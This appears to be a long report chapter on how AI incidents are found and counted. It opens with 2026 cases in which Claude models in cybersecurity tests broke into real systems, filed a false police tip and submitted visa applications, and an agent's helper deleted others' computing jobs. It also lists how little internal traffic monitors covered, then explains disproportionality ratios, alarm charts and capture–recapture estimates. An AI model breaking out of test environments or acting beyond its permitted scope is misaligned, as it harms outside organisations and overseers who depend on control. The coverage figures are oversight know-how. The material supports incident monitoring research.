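OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified three incidents by the next day. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed anything, so a search of victims' reports would have missed both.

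That first review also missed a case. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of tests that had internet access. Staff found the missing set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and it contained the January incident. A better classifier would still have missed the case, because the classifier was never run on those transcripts, and so would an audit sample drawn from the 141,006 runs. A developer therefore has to check that its list of logs is complete before it can trust any estimate based on them.

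According to a statement quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), Anthropic then widened the search to less serious behaviour and so found most of the cases it disclosed in October. These cases included the false police tip and the visa forms. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* cites a White House statement that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September.

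Accounts conflict on when the visa applications were submitted. PJ Media cites a State Department official who dated 19 applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates all 20 to 2026, 19 of them in August. Anthropic took about 13 months to notice most of the applications if the first account is right, and less than two months if the second is.

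The police already had a record of the false tip, but their website had filed it as spam and nothing in it indicated that an AI system was involved. Anthropic told them about it on 7 October, nine days after finding it. The police department called the delay unacceptable, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

In each case, the date of discovery depended on when somebody decided to look. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that few other developers could run a search on this scale. A developer that never searches may have a cleaner public record than one that does. The disclosures between July and October 2026 covered events from as early as January, or August 2025 if the State Department's dates are right, so analysts should count incidents by the date they happened.

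Both companies have promised faster detection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors tests in real time. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier directly addresses the break-ins, but it might not have stopped the false tip, because some of Anthropic's tests allow internet access on purpose and the model's instructions did not forbid submitting forms.

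### What monitoring leaves out

Even developers that monitor their systems examine only part of the traffic. The rud.is blog lists the share of Anthropic's internal use that two automated monitors covered by mid-2026. One monitor checked only the model's output, and the other also checked the prompts.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor read | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning in common agent tools | Output only | All |
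| Other extended reasoning with signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all fell into the 0.2% category. Even if a perfect monitor reads a random 0.2% of items and finds no failures, the full traffic could still contain up to about 1,500. The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit at about three expected failures in the sample, and each sampled item stands for 500.

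The chance of catching a particular failure also depends on whether the developer samples whole runs or individual outputs. If the monitor reads 0.2% of whole runs, it has a 1 in 500 chance of seeing any given run. If it reads 0.2% of individual outputs, it has an 86% chance of seeing at least one output from a run of 1,000, but that output may look harmless without the rest of the run.

Human reviewers at Anthropic receive about 50 cases a week, after a second stage removes likely false alarms. One failure in 2026 never reached them. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task, and one of the agent's helpers deleted a large number of computing jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to check this against.

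NIST's report, also known as NIST AI 800-4, describes similar problems across the industry. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They list gaps and barriers that affect every kind of monitoring:

- Developers lack trusted standards for monitoring, and one participant said it was often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how".
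- Methods that work for one use of AI may not suit another.
- Companies seldom record how uncertain their monitoring results are.
- Developers, hosting companies and the businesses that use a model each see only part of what happens.
- Human reviewers cannot keep up as use grows, and monitoring costs money and needs scarce experts.
- Competitive pressure discourages oversight and openness.

The report collects expert opinion, so it does not show how common each problem is. Its workshops took place a year before the 2026 incidents, but those incidents fit several items on the list. An outside partner had built the tests in which Claude models broke into real systems, and neither company knew that the test machines could reach the internet.

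Organisations cannot see some of the AI use that affects them. Participants told NIST that employees sometimes use AI services through personal accounts even when their employer provides an approved tool. If an agent on such an account deletes a company file, the AI developer may have a log of it, but the company's own monitoring will have no record.

### Privacy limits on log review

Conversations can contain medical details, trade secrets and names, so a developer cannot simply let reviewers read everything or hand its logs to outside researchers. Rao and colleagues cite work showing that the law may forbid companies to share personal data without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Even after names are removed, the times and details of an agent's actions can identify its user.

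Developers have protected users' privacy in two ways when searching their logs. Clio, and a similar OpenAI study of how people use ChatGPT, publish only aggregated results, which protects users but can hide a rare failure inside a large group. Other systems keep the review inside the company and rely on separate privacy safeguards. That allows more detailed searches, but outsiders have to trust the company's count of failures.

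How long a developer keeps its logs matters as much as who may read them. Anthropic has contracts with some business customers to keep none of their data. According to rud.is, the company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that only become visible over many requests. But Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip and about seven months to find the January break-in. It still had both transcripts because they came from its own tests. If the same events had occurred in customer traffic with a 30-day limit, the transcripts would have been deleted before anyone looked.

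Missing logs also bias the estimates. Banks and hospitals have strong reasons to refuse data retention, and their failures may differ from those of hobby programmers. If a fifth of the traffic leaves no log, a developer who audits the rest perfectly still has to guess whether the unlogged traffic has the same failure rate.

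## How can a real pattern in the reports be told from chance?

Drug regulators often don't know how many people take a medicine, and they never hear about many of its side effects. They therefore use disproportionality analysis, which checks whether a harm makes up a much larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about other drugs. A disproportionate share is called a signal, and it is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm. The same arithmetic would work on reports about AI products, but no published analysis appears to have applied it to an AI incident database.

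### Comparing one product with all the others

A hypothetical database holds 10,100 reports about AI products. Product X is a coding agent, and harm Y is deleting files that users wanted to keep.

| | Harm Y | Other harms | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product X | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| All other products | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the share of reports that concern harm Y:

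$$\text{PRR} = \frac{20/100}{100/10{,}000} = \frac{0.20}{0.01} = 20$$

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares the number of Y reports per report of any other harm:

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{20/80}{100/9{,}900} = 24.75$$

Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 to 42, so chance alone is a poor explanation. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, list the usual thresholds. One common rule flags a pair if it has at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-square of at least 4. (Chi-square measures how far a table departs from what one would expect if product and harm were unrelated.)

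These ratios are useful when exposure is unknown because exposure cancels out. Each count is exposure times harm rate times recording probability, and both counts in the row for product X contain the same exposure. If X's users report every kind of harm twice as often as other people, that factor cancels too. What remains is

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{\text{rate of Y for X} \,/\, \text{rate of Y for others}}{\text{rate of other harms for X} \,/\, \text{rate of other harms for others}}$$

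A product can have a high ratio and still cause the harm less often than other products. Suppose people used X 10 million times and all the other products together 10 million times, and every harm was equally likely to be recorded. X would then delete files one-fifth as often per use as the others (20 reports against 100). Its ratio would still be high, because the gap between X and the others is even larger for other kinds of harm (80 reports against 9,900).

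Cutroneo and colleagues cite a check of 100 randomly chosen disproportionality studies of drugs. Many overstated the evidence for a causal link or wrongly used disproportionality ratios to compare the safety of drugs. When researchers have compared these ratios with risks measured in proper studies, the correlation was moderate to weak.

### An example from AI medical devices

The closest available data come from MAUDE, the US database of medical device reports. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) collected 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Its breakdown by device type contains the numbers needed to calculate disproportionality ratios, though the paper did not calculate them.

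| | Injury reports | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario blood glucose monitor | 42 | 275 | 15.3% |
| All other AI devices | 42 | 668 | 6.3% |
| All others except a microbe identification system | 39 | 349 | 11.2% |

Compared with all other devices, the glucose monitor has a PRR of 2.4 and a chi-square of about 18, so the usual rule would flag it. But nearly half of the other reports concern a laboratory system that identifies microbes in samples, and only 3 of its 319 reports describe an injury. When that system is excluded, the PRR falls to 1.4 and the chi-square to about 2, so the rule would no longer flag the monitor.

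The two comparisons answer different questions, and neither is wrong. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend starting with the whole database and using narrower comparison groups as a check. A narrow group can mislead, because comparing a cancer drug only with other cancer drugs can hide the heart damage that many of them cause.

Babic and colleagues warn against judging the quality of either product from these numbers, since a manufacturer may have many reports simply because it is diligent about filing them. The concentration of reports is also uncertain. The paper states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but in its own breakdown the four largest product groups account for only 82%.

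Other researchers have prepared some of what a proper analysis would need. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* matches AI devices to MAUDE reports and sorts the problems into 27 categories, which could serve as the columns of such a table. *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing* (Kelly, Stanford and colleagues, 2026) applies disproportionality analysis to device reports, but only for pelvic mesh, which contains no AI.

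### When a product has only one or two reports

A table of AI products and harms would be mostly empty. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), the companies listed most often as deployers in the AI Incident Database were Tesla, with 39 entries, and Facebook, with 36. If those entries were spread evenly over ten types of harm, each of the two companies would have about four per type, and most other companies would have none or one.

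Small counts produce extreme ratios of observed to expected reports. The expected count for a product-harm pair is the product's total times the harm's total, divided by all reports. If the expected count is 0.1 and one report arrives, the ratio is 10. At least one report would arrive by chance about 10% of the time, so a database with thousands of such pairs would contain hundreds of ratios of at least 10 produced by chance alone.

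Shrinkage pulls such ratios towards 1 by adding a small constant to both numbers, usually one half:

$$\frac{N + 0.5}{E + 0.5} = \frac{1 + 0.5}{0.1 + 0.5} = 2.5$$

$N$ is the observed count and $E$ is the expected count. With 100 reports where 10 were expected, the same formula gives 9.6 instead of the unadjusted 10, so shrinkage hardly changes a ratio based on many reports.

The half in the shrunken ratio comes from a Bayesian argument. Before looking at a pair, the analyst assumes that its true ratio is probably near 1 but could be much lower or higher, and represents this with a gamma distribution, a curve over positive numbers. *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance* (2025) sets out the version in which both parameters are 0.5. After $N$ reports, the updated distribution has parameters $N + 0.5$ and $E + 0.5$, and its average is the shrunken ratio.

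The information component (IC) is the same ratio on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{IC} = \log_2 \frac{N + 0.5}{E + 0.5}$$

An IC of 0 means that the pair has as many reports as expected, and each additional unit means a doubling. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of diabetes drugs, gives an approximate formula for the lower end of its 95% interval:

$$\text{IC}_{025} = \text{IC} - \frac{3.3}{(N + 0.5)^{1/2}} - \frac{2}{(N + 0.5)^{3/2}}$$

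Analysts usually flag a pair if this lower limit is above 0. Product X and harm Y have an expected count of 1.19, an IC of 3.6 and a lower limit of about 2.9, well above 0. The pair with a single report has an IC of 1.3 but a lower limit of about −2.5, so it doesn't meet the threshold.

Empirical Bayes methods let the database determine how much to shrink. The best known is the Gamma–Poisson Shrinker, which the US Food and Drug Administration uses in a version for many drugs and events. It works in three steps:

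1. It assumes that the true ratios of all pairs come from a mixture of two gamma distributions, for example one for ordinary pairs and one for unusual pairs. It estimates the shape of both, and the share of pairs in each, from the whole database.
2. It combines this mixture with the count for one pair to get a range of plausible ratios for that pair.
3. It reports the geometric mean of that range, the EBGM, whose calculation *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) describes. It also reports the value that the true ratio exceeds with 95% probability, called the EB05.

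The usual rule is to flag a pair if its EB05 is above 2, according to *A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection* (2025). With the simpler prior of 0.5 instead of a fitted mixture, the corresponding figure would be about 8 for product X and harm Y, and about 0.3 for the pair with one report.

The size of the ratio matters as well as its statistical significance. If there are 10,500 reports where 10,000 were expected, chance is very unlikely to explain the excess, but a small difference in reporting habits could produce a 5% excess. For this reason, Norén, Hopstadius and Bate argue in *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery* (2011) that significance tests are inadequate on their own.

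### How well these methods find known drug harms

The EU continuously screens its database of drug reactions with the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), a disproportionality method. According to *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions*, such methods can detect problems years earlier than traditional manual methods. Hochberg, Hauben and colleagues (2009) note in *An Evaluation of Three Signal-Detection Algorithms* that they also raise many false alarms. In the EU, people have to check large numbers of flagged drug-reaction pairs by hand.

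*Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* cites a comparison of algorithms for detecting drug harms across the databases of national agencies, international organisations and drug companies. No algorithm was consistently best, and those that found more of the true harms often had lower precision. Precision also fell over a drug's life, as reports became more numerous and varied.

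The threshold probably deserves more attention than the statistic. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* reports that PROTECT, a European research consortium, concluded that analysts can choose a statistic mainly for convenience. They should set the threshold according to how early they want a warning and how many signals they have the capacity to check. Newer methods do little to change this. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) describes tests in which flexible Bayesian models estimated signal strength better than older ones but detected signals about equally well.

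Cutroneo and colleagues consider the ratios most useful for rare events that drugs typically cause, such as certain heart rhythm disorders, and less useful for events that are common even without drugs, such as cancer. By the same logic, the ratios should work better for an agent that impersonates another model than for a rejected job application, which usually has nothing to do with a faulty algorithm.

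These results cannot supply a recall or precision figure for AI products. Researchers can test drug methods against lists of confirmed side effects, but nobody has such a list for AI.

### Publicity, duplicates and dominant harms

A ratio can change greatly when nothing about the product has changed. Each row below alters the original example in one way.

| Change | Harm Y, product X | Harm Y, other products | PRR |
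|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 100 | 100 of 10,000 | 20 |
| An analyst finds that 15 of X's 20 reports describe one event | 6 of 86 | 100 of 10,000 | 7 |
| A news story prompts 20 more users of X to report old deletions | 40 of 120 | 100 of 10,000 | 33 |
| X attracts 900 reports of a different harm | 20 of 1,000 | 100 of 10,000 | 2 |
| A scandal about another product adds 1,900 reports of harm Y | 20 of 100 | 2,000 of 11,900 | 1.2 |

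The last two rows show masking, in which one heavily reported harm or product hides a signal elsewhere. Analysts check for masking by leaving out the dominant reports and recalculating the ratio. To check for the effect of publicity, they compare the ratio before and after the news story.

Duplicate reports are a serious risk in AI records. If the Loss of Control Observatory had not merged posts about the same event, the viral story of the deleted emails would have looked like a strong signal against one product. Matching software, such as the program Russo and colleagues tested, could group many reports of the same event before anyone calculates a ratio.

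The way people use a product can also create a signal. Diabetes raises the risk of pancreatitis, so a diabetes drug can appear to cause it. Similarly, if most of the "other products" in the example are chatbots that cannot access users' files, product X could have a PRR of 20 only because it is a coding agent. Comparing it with other coding agents would be fairer, although users may still give the most capable agent the riskiest tasks.

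Drug regulators therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to read the reports. They check whether the problem is new, whether the reports are detailed enough to judge, and whether they describe a similar course of events. For a coding agent, a reviewer would want to know what the user had asked for and whether the agent ran the delete command.

### Watching a count over time

A regulator may also want to know whether reports of one harm from one product have started to rise. If two reports a month are normal, a month with four or five is not unusual enough to prove anything. A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician Ewan Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses until they become convincing:

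$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the number of reports in month $t$, and $k$ is an allowance that the chart subtracts each month. The sum $S_t$ never falls below zero, so a quiet year does not delay a later warning. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$.

For counts of this kind, the best allowance for detecting a rise from two reports a month to four is $(4-2)/\ln(4/2) \approx 2.9$, which rounds to 3. The table uses an allowance of 3 and a threshold of 5.

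| Month | Reports | Reports minus 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | +2 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | +1 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | +2 | 6 (alarm) |

At the normal rate, a month with five or more reports occurs about once in 19 months, so no single month here would justify an alarm. Four high months in a row are much less likely to occur by chance.

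The threshold determines how many false alarms one accepts in exchange for an earlier warning. These averages assume that monthly counts vary only by chance around a constant rate.

| Threshold | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 months | 3.3 months |
| 5 | About 190 months | 5.2 months |

Lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 gives a warning two months earlier but causes about five times as many false alarms. The earlier warning may be worth the extra false alarms if the harm is a death, but probably not if it is a lost file that the user can restore.

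*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, proposes a reporting system for AI and cites the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US monitoring programme, as evidence that continuous analysis detects problems faster. However, publicity and growth in use can also trigger alarms on a chart based on reports alone. If exposure is known, the analyst can raise the allowance in step with it. Otherwise, an alarm shows only that the number of reports has risen.

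### Looking for clusters

Sometimes nobody knows in advance when or where to look. Suppose 24 reports arrive in a year and 13 of them fall within three consecutive months, where one would expect 6. If the analyst had chosen those three months beforehand, the probability of 13 or more by chance would be about 0.2%. But a year contains ten such periods, so the probability that at least one of them has 13 or more could be as high as 2%. If the analyst repeats the search in 20 regions with 24 reports each, the probability of at least one false cluster could be as high as 35%.

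A scan statistic corrects for this search. It moves windows of different lengths across the data and scores each one by how poorly chance explains it. In Martin Kulldorff's widely used version, a window with $c$ reports where $e$ were expected, out of $n$ in total, has the score

$$c \ln\frac{c}{e} + (n - c)\ln\frac{n - c}{n - e}$$

The analysis considers only windows with more reports than expected. The three-month cluster scores 4.6. A single month with 6 reports where 2 were expected has a higher ratio of actual to expected reports, but scores only 3.0 because it contains fewer reports. The computer then scatters the 24 reports at random over the year, finds the highest score in any window, and repeats this thousands of times. If only 1% of these random years produce a score of 4.6 or more, the cluster is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the analyst searched many windows to find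 it.

The windows can also cover places, or places and times together. For software, grouping reports by version, language or type of customer may be more informative than grouping them by region, since a faulty update affects its users wherever they live. The expected counts have to reflect how many people use each version and how readily they report. Without that adjustment, a scan of news-based records would mostly find clusters in English-speaking countries.

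### Reports that arrive late

Recent months always look too quiet because some reports about them have not arrived yet. If past delays are known, an analyst can correct for this:

$$\text{estimated final count} = \frac{\text{reports so far}}{\text{share that normally arrives by now}}$$

Here is an invented example from the end of September.

| Month of the event | Reports so far | Share that normally arrives by now | Estimated final count |
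|---|---|---|---|
| July | 9 | 90% | 10 |
| August | 7 | 70% | 10 |
| September | 4 | 40% | 10 |

The corrected counts are flat, although the raw counts make the problem look as if it is disappearing. The September figure is very uncertain, since four reports are compatible with a final average from about 3 to 26. An alarm based on it would be early but often wrong. The correction also covers only reports that eventually arrive, so it does not estimate events that nobody reports.

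Correcting for reporting delays works poorly if the delays change, for example when a developer searches its old logs and finds many incidents at once, as happened in 2026. Counting those incidents by date of disclosure would have shown a surge in October, while counting them by date of occurrence would have missed them until then. The correction is impossible for reports that lack the date of the event, such as 32% of the AI device reports that Babic and colleagues studied.

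### Testing thousands of pairs

A database with 100 products and 50 types of harm has 5,000 pairs to test. If an analyst flags every pair whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely above 1, they will flag about 2.5% of harmless pairs by chance, or 125 pairs if all 5,000 are harmless. Cumulative-sum charts have the same problem. If each chart gives a false alarm every 190 months on average, 5,000 charts would give about 26 false alarms a month.

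The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 5,000 pairs below 5%, each pair has to be tested at an error rate of 0.001%. For a pair with one expected report, that raises the number of reports needed to flag it from four to nine, so the database would have to record five more harms before the pair was flagged.

A less strict approach accepts some false alarms but limits their share of the flagged pairs. With a false discovery rate of 10%, a list of 40 flagged pairs would contain about four false ones on average, which may be acceptable if a person checks each pair anyway. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 drug safety studies, most of which did not deal adequately with multiple testing.

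Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a method for finding groups of people whom a system harms unusually often. It compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the users, and accounts for both many tests and repeated checks.

One version works like a series of bets. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users, and the analyst wants an alarm if it makes up more than 20% of reports. The analyst starts with 1 unit of money and bets on every report. A report from the group multiplies the money by 1.8, and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the group's true share of reports is 20%, the bets are fair, because $0.2 \times 1.8 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 1$. The chance that the money ever reaches 290 units is then at most 1 in 290, no matter how often the analyst checks the total.

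This explains why testing many groups costs less here than one might expect. To keep the overall false-alarm risk at 10%, the analyst needs 10 units for one group, 290 for 29 groups and 29,000 for 2,900 groups. If half of all reports come from the group, the money grows by about 20% per report on average, so the alarm takes about 13, 31 and 56 reports respectively. (The actual method adjusts the size of the bets as it learns.)

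Dai and colleagues replayed US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in 2021. They tested 29 groups defined by age and sex. The betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports. A version with a less strict guarantee flagged them on 22 February, after 34 reports. Both versions used an alarm threshold of twice the group's share of vaccinated people.

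The test was easier than real monitoring because Dai and colleagues already knew that myocarditis was the side effect to look for. A regulator watching for every side effect would have had to correct for many more tests. An alarm also depends on how readily each group reports. If a group makes up 1.75 times its expected share of reports, but its members report up to 1.25 times as readily as average, its true risk is at least $1.75/1.25 = 1.4$ times the average. If they might report twice as readily, reporting alone could explain the alarm.

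Dai and colleagues also tested the method on mortgage decisions, but not on complaints about an AI product. They exclude catalogues of separate, large-scale AI accidents, because the method needs many individual reports about the same system and a known population of users. Developers are more likely than public databases to have both.

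## How can the number of unrecorded incidents be estimated?

Disproportionality ratios and alarms work only with existing reports. Estimating how many incidents nobody recorded requires at least two sources. If two organisations record incidents separately, the overlap between their lists indicates how many incidents both missed. Biologists used this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They marked and released some fish, then checked how many fish in a second catch were marked. Researchers have since used it to estimate the number of war deaths and trafficking victims, but nobody appears to have published such an estimate for AI incidents.

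### Two overlapping lists

Suppose one list contains 200 incidents, another contains 150, and 60 incidents are on both. The first list then contains 60 of the second list's 150 incidents, or 40%. If the second list is a fair sample of all incidents, the first should also contain about 40% of all incidents, which puts the total at 500:

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{200 \times 150}{60} = 500$$

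Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the number of incidents on both. Together the lists contain 290 different incidents (200 + 150 − 60), so 210 are on neither.

This formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer if the lists share nothing. Douglas Chapman's version from 1951 corrects for both problems:

$$\hat N = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{201 \times 151}{61} - 1 \approx 497$$

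Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 417 to 576. That interval allows only for chance and takes four assumptions for granted:

- Closed population: both lists cover the same set of events. If one list includes near-misses and the other doesn't, they overlap less and the estimate is too high.
- Correct matching: the analyst can tell which entries describe the same incident.
- Equal chances: every incident is as likely as any other to enter a given list.
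- Independent lists: being on one list does not change an incident's chance of being on the other.

### Why news-based lists give too low a total

Suppose 1,000 incidents actually occurred. Independent lists of 200 and 150 incidents would share about 30 of them, because 20% of 15% of 1,000 is 30. But if both lists rely on news reports, an incident that makes the news is likely to appear in both, and they might share 60. An analyst who assumed the lists were independent would then estimate a total of 500, half the true number.

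Mengesha and colleagues think the sources of the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are likely to overlap substantially, so the two probably have this problem. Nobody knows whether their shared dependence on headlines doubles the overlap, as in this example, or multiplies it by ten.

Two lists can overlap too much even if their editors never read the same article, because some incidents are easier for everyone to find. In the next example, each list has an 80% chance of including a dramatic incident and a 5% chance of including a quiet one.

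| | True number | On each list | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic incidents | 100 | 80 | 64 | 100 |
| Quiet incidents | 900 | 45 | 2.25 | 900 |
| All incidents together | 1,000 | 125 | 66.25 | 236 |

An analyst who pools the two groups misses three-quarters of the incidents. Estimating each group separately, which statisticians call stratification, gives the right total on average. But the estimate for quiet incidents depends on just two or three that appear on both lists. It would be 2,025 if the lists shared one quiet incident and 506 if they shared four.

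Dependence can also have the opposite effect. People who use a confidential channel, such as the one ECRI runs for health workers, may be people who would never speak to a journalist. That channel would then share fewer incidents with a news database than chance predicts, which would make the estimate too high.

### What matching errors do

The earlier lists of 200 and 150 incidents have 60 in common. If the analyst fails to recognise 15 of those shared incidents, the overlap falls to 45 and the estimate rises to 667. If the analyst instead wrongly matches 15 pairs of separate incidents, the overlap rises to 75 and the estimate falls to 400.

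*Adult mortality before and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of deaths in nine communities in Yemen, warns of both errors. Informants could not always recall full names, and many people had the same name. Reports of AI incidents often don't name a victim, so two posts about a coding agent that erased a database in March may describe the same event or separate ones.

Errors can also cancel each other out. If shared headlines double the overlap from 30 to 60 and poor matching then misses half of it, the analyst gets the true total of 1,000 by luck. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that the assumptions hold.

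### Adding a third list

A third list can reveal that the first two depend on each other. Suppose insurers have a list of 100 claims for AI incidents, and press coverage doesn't affect who files a claim. The true total is again 1,000, and the two news databases share 60 incidents.

| | In both news databases | First database only | Second database only | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the insurers' list | 6 | 14 | 9 | 71 |
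| Not on the insurers' list | 54 | 126 | 81 | ? |

The news databases contain 290 incidents between them, including only 29 of the insurers' 100. This suggests that they hold 29% of all incidents, so the estimated total is 290/0.29 = 1,000. An estimate from the news databases alone would be 500.

Log-linear models extend this reasoning to more complicated patterns. They express the logarithm of the expected number in each cell of the table as a sum of terms. With three lists, the usual model is

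$$\log \mu_{abc} = u + u_A a + u_B b + u_C c + u_{AB}\,ab + u_{AC}\,ac + u_{BC}\,bc$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1 if an incident is on that list and 0 if it isn't. The single-letter terms allow the lists to differ in length. The two-letter terms allow any pair of lists to overlap more or less than chance would predict. Solving for the empty cell gives

$$\hat n_{000} = \frac{n_{111}\, n_{100}\, n_{010}\, n_{001}}{n_{110}\, n_{101}\, n_{011}} = \frac{6 \times 126 \times 81 \times 71}{54 \times 14 \times 9} = 639$$

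Adding the 361 incidents that are on at least one list again gives 1,000.

The model has seven terms and the table has seven known counts, so the model fits any data perfectly. The data therefore cannot be used to test whether the model also needs a term for all three lists together. Suppose press coverage encourages people to file claims, so that insurers hear of 30% of the incidents in at least one of the news databases and 10% of the rest. The same formula then gives a total of only 527, even though the model allows every pair of lists to be dependent.

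Adding lists provides more information but also more ways to combine it. With six lists, a case can appear on 63 different combinations of lists, many of which contain no cases, and the number of possible models is enormous. Silverman used six lists to produce the UK government's estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 victims of modern slavery. He later found, in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019), that a small proportion of the possible models give rather different answers, and that another method of choosing a model might select one of these.

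Latent class models avoid some of these choices. They assume that cases fall into hidden groups, each with its own chance of entering each list, and infer the groups from the patterns in the data. But Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont (2019) point out in *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* that any model is fitted only to cases that are on at least one list. Its estimate is good only if the same relationships hold for cases that are on no list.

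Researchers can test a method on a group whose size they know. For example, they can treat everyone on one list as the whole population, estimate its size from the other lists, and compare the result with the true number. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) uses subsets with known totals to check estimates of modern slavery. A good result supports the method for people on that list, but people on no list may differ from them.

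### A lower bound, and what stays invisible

If the assumptions are too doubtful for an estimate of the total, an analyst can settle for a minimum. Anne Chao's lower bound from 1987 uses the number of incidents on exactly one list, $f_1$, and on exactly two lists, $f_2$. For $t$ lists of roughly similar length,

$$\text{unseen incidents} \;\ge\; \frac{t-1}{2t} \times \frac{f_1^2}{f_2}$$

In the insurer example, 278 incidents are on one list and 77 are on two. The bound is $278^2/(3 \times 77) \approx 335$ unseen incidents, or at least 696 in total. The bound is usually too low because hard-to-record incidents make up a larger share of unseen incidents than of listed ones.

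The estimate is no longer a lower bound if the matching is poor. When the analyst misses a match, one incident on two lists is counted as two incidents on one list each, so $f_1$ rises and $f_2$ falls. If the analyst missed 30 of the 77 pairs, the estimate would be about 1,200, which is higher than the true total.

No variant of this method can count events that had no chance of entering any list. If another 10,000 programmers told no one that they had restored files deleted by their agents, the table would not change and the estimate would still be 1,000. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* acknowledges that possibly none of its lists had enough coverage to detect deaths in smaller towns. Two of the lists also drew on social media, so they were not clearly independent.

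Mengesha and colleagues' counts of chatbot cases show how large this gap could be for AI. For 2025, they found six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts in the AI Incident Database and three broadly similar ones in the OECD's monitor. Chapman's formula gives a total of 6 if all three are also in the database and 27 if none is. Mengesha and colleagues separately estimate from usage figures that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million US conversations that year.

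The estimate of 4 million is rough because it applies OpenAI's published rates to other companies' chatbots. It also counts bad responses, most of which may have injured nobody. But almost none of those conversations could have reached a newspaper, so comparing two news databases could not have revealed them.

### The dispute over Peru's war dead

In 2003, Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission used capture–recapture to estimate how many people died in the country's internal conflict between 1980 and 2000. It had six lists documenting about 22,000 deaths and estimated a total of 69,280. It attributed 31,331 of the estimated deaths to the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group, and 20,458 to the state.

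Deaths caused by the Shining Path were the most difficult to estimate. Human rights groups had mostly documented killings by the state, while the commission's own list contained nearly all the known killings by the guerrillas, so in most regions the lists overlapped too little for a direct estimate. The analysts instead estimated the deaths caused by both sides together and subtracted their estimate for the state alone.

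In *A truth commission did not tell the truth*, Rendon (2019) calls for the commission's analysts to retract these estimates. He argues that subtracting one estimate from another is an improvised method that nobody has used before or since. In 26 regions, the chosen models implied a negative number of Shining Path killings for at least one combination of lists. Only one of 58 regions met the analysts' own statistical standards.

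Rendon preferred to estimate directly in the nine regions with enough overlap and extend the results to the rest of the country. His main estimate was 18,341 killings by the Shining Path. In an earlier article, he estimated about 48,000 deaths in total and attributed more of them to the state than to the guerrillas.

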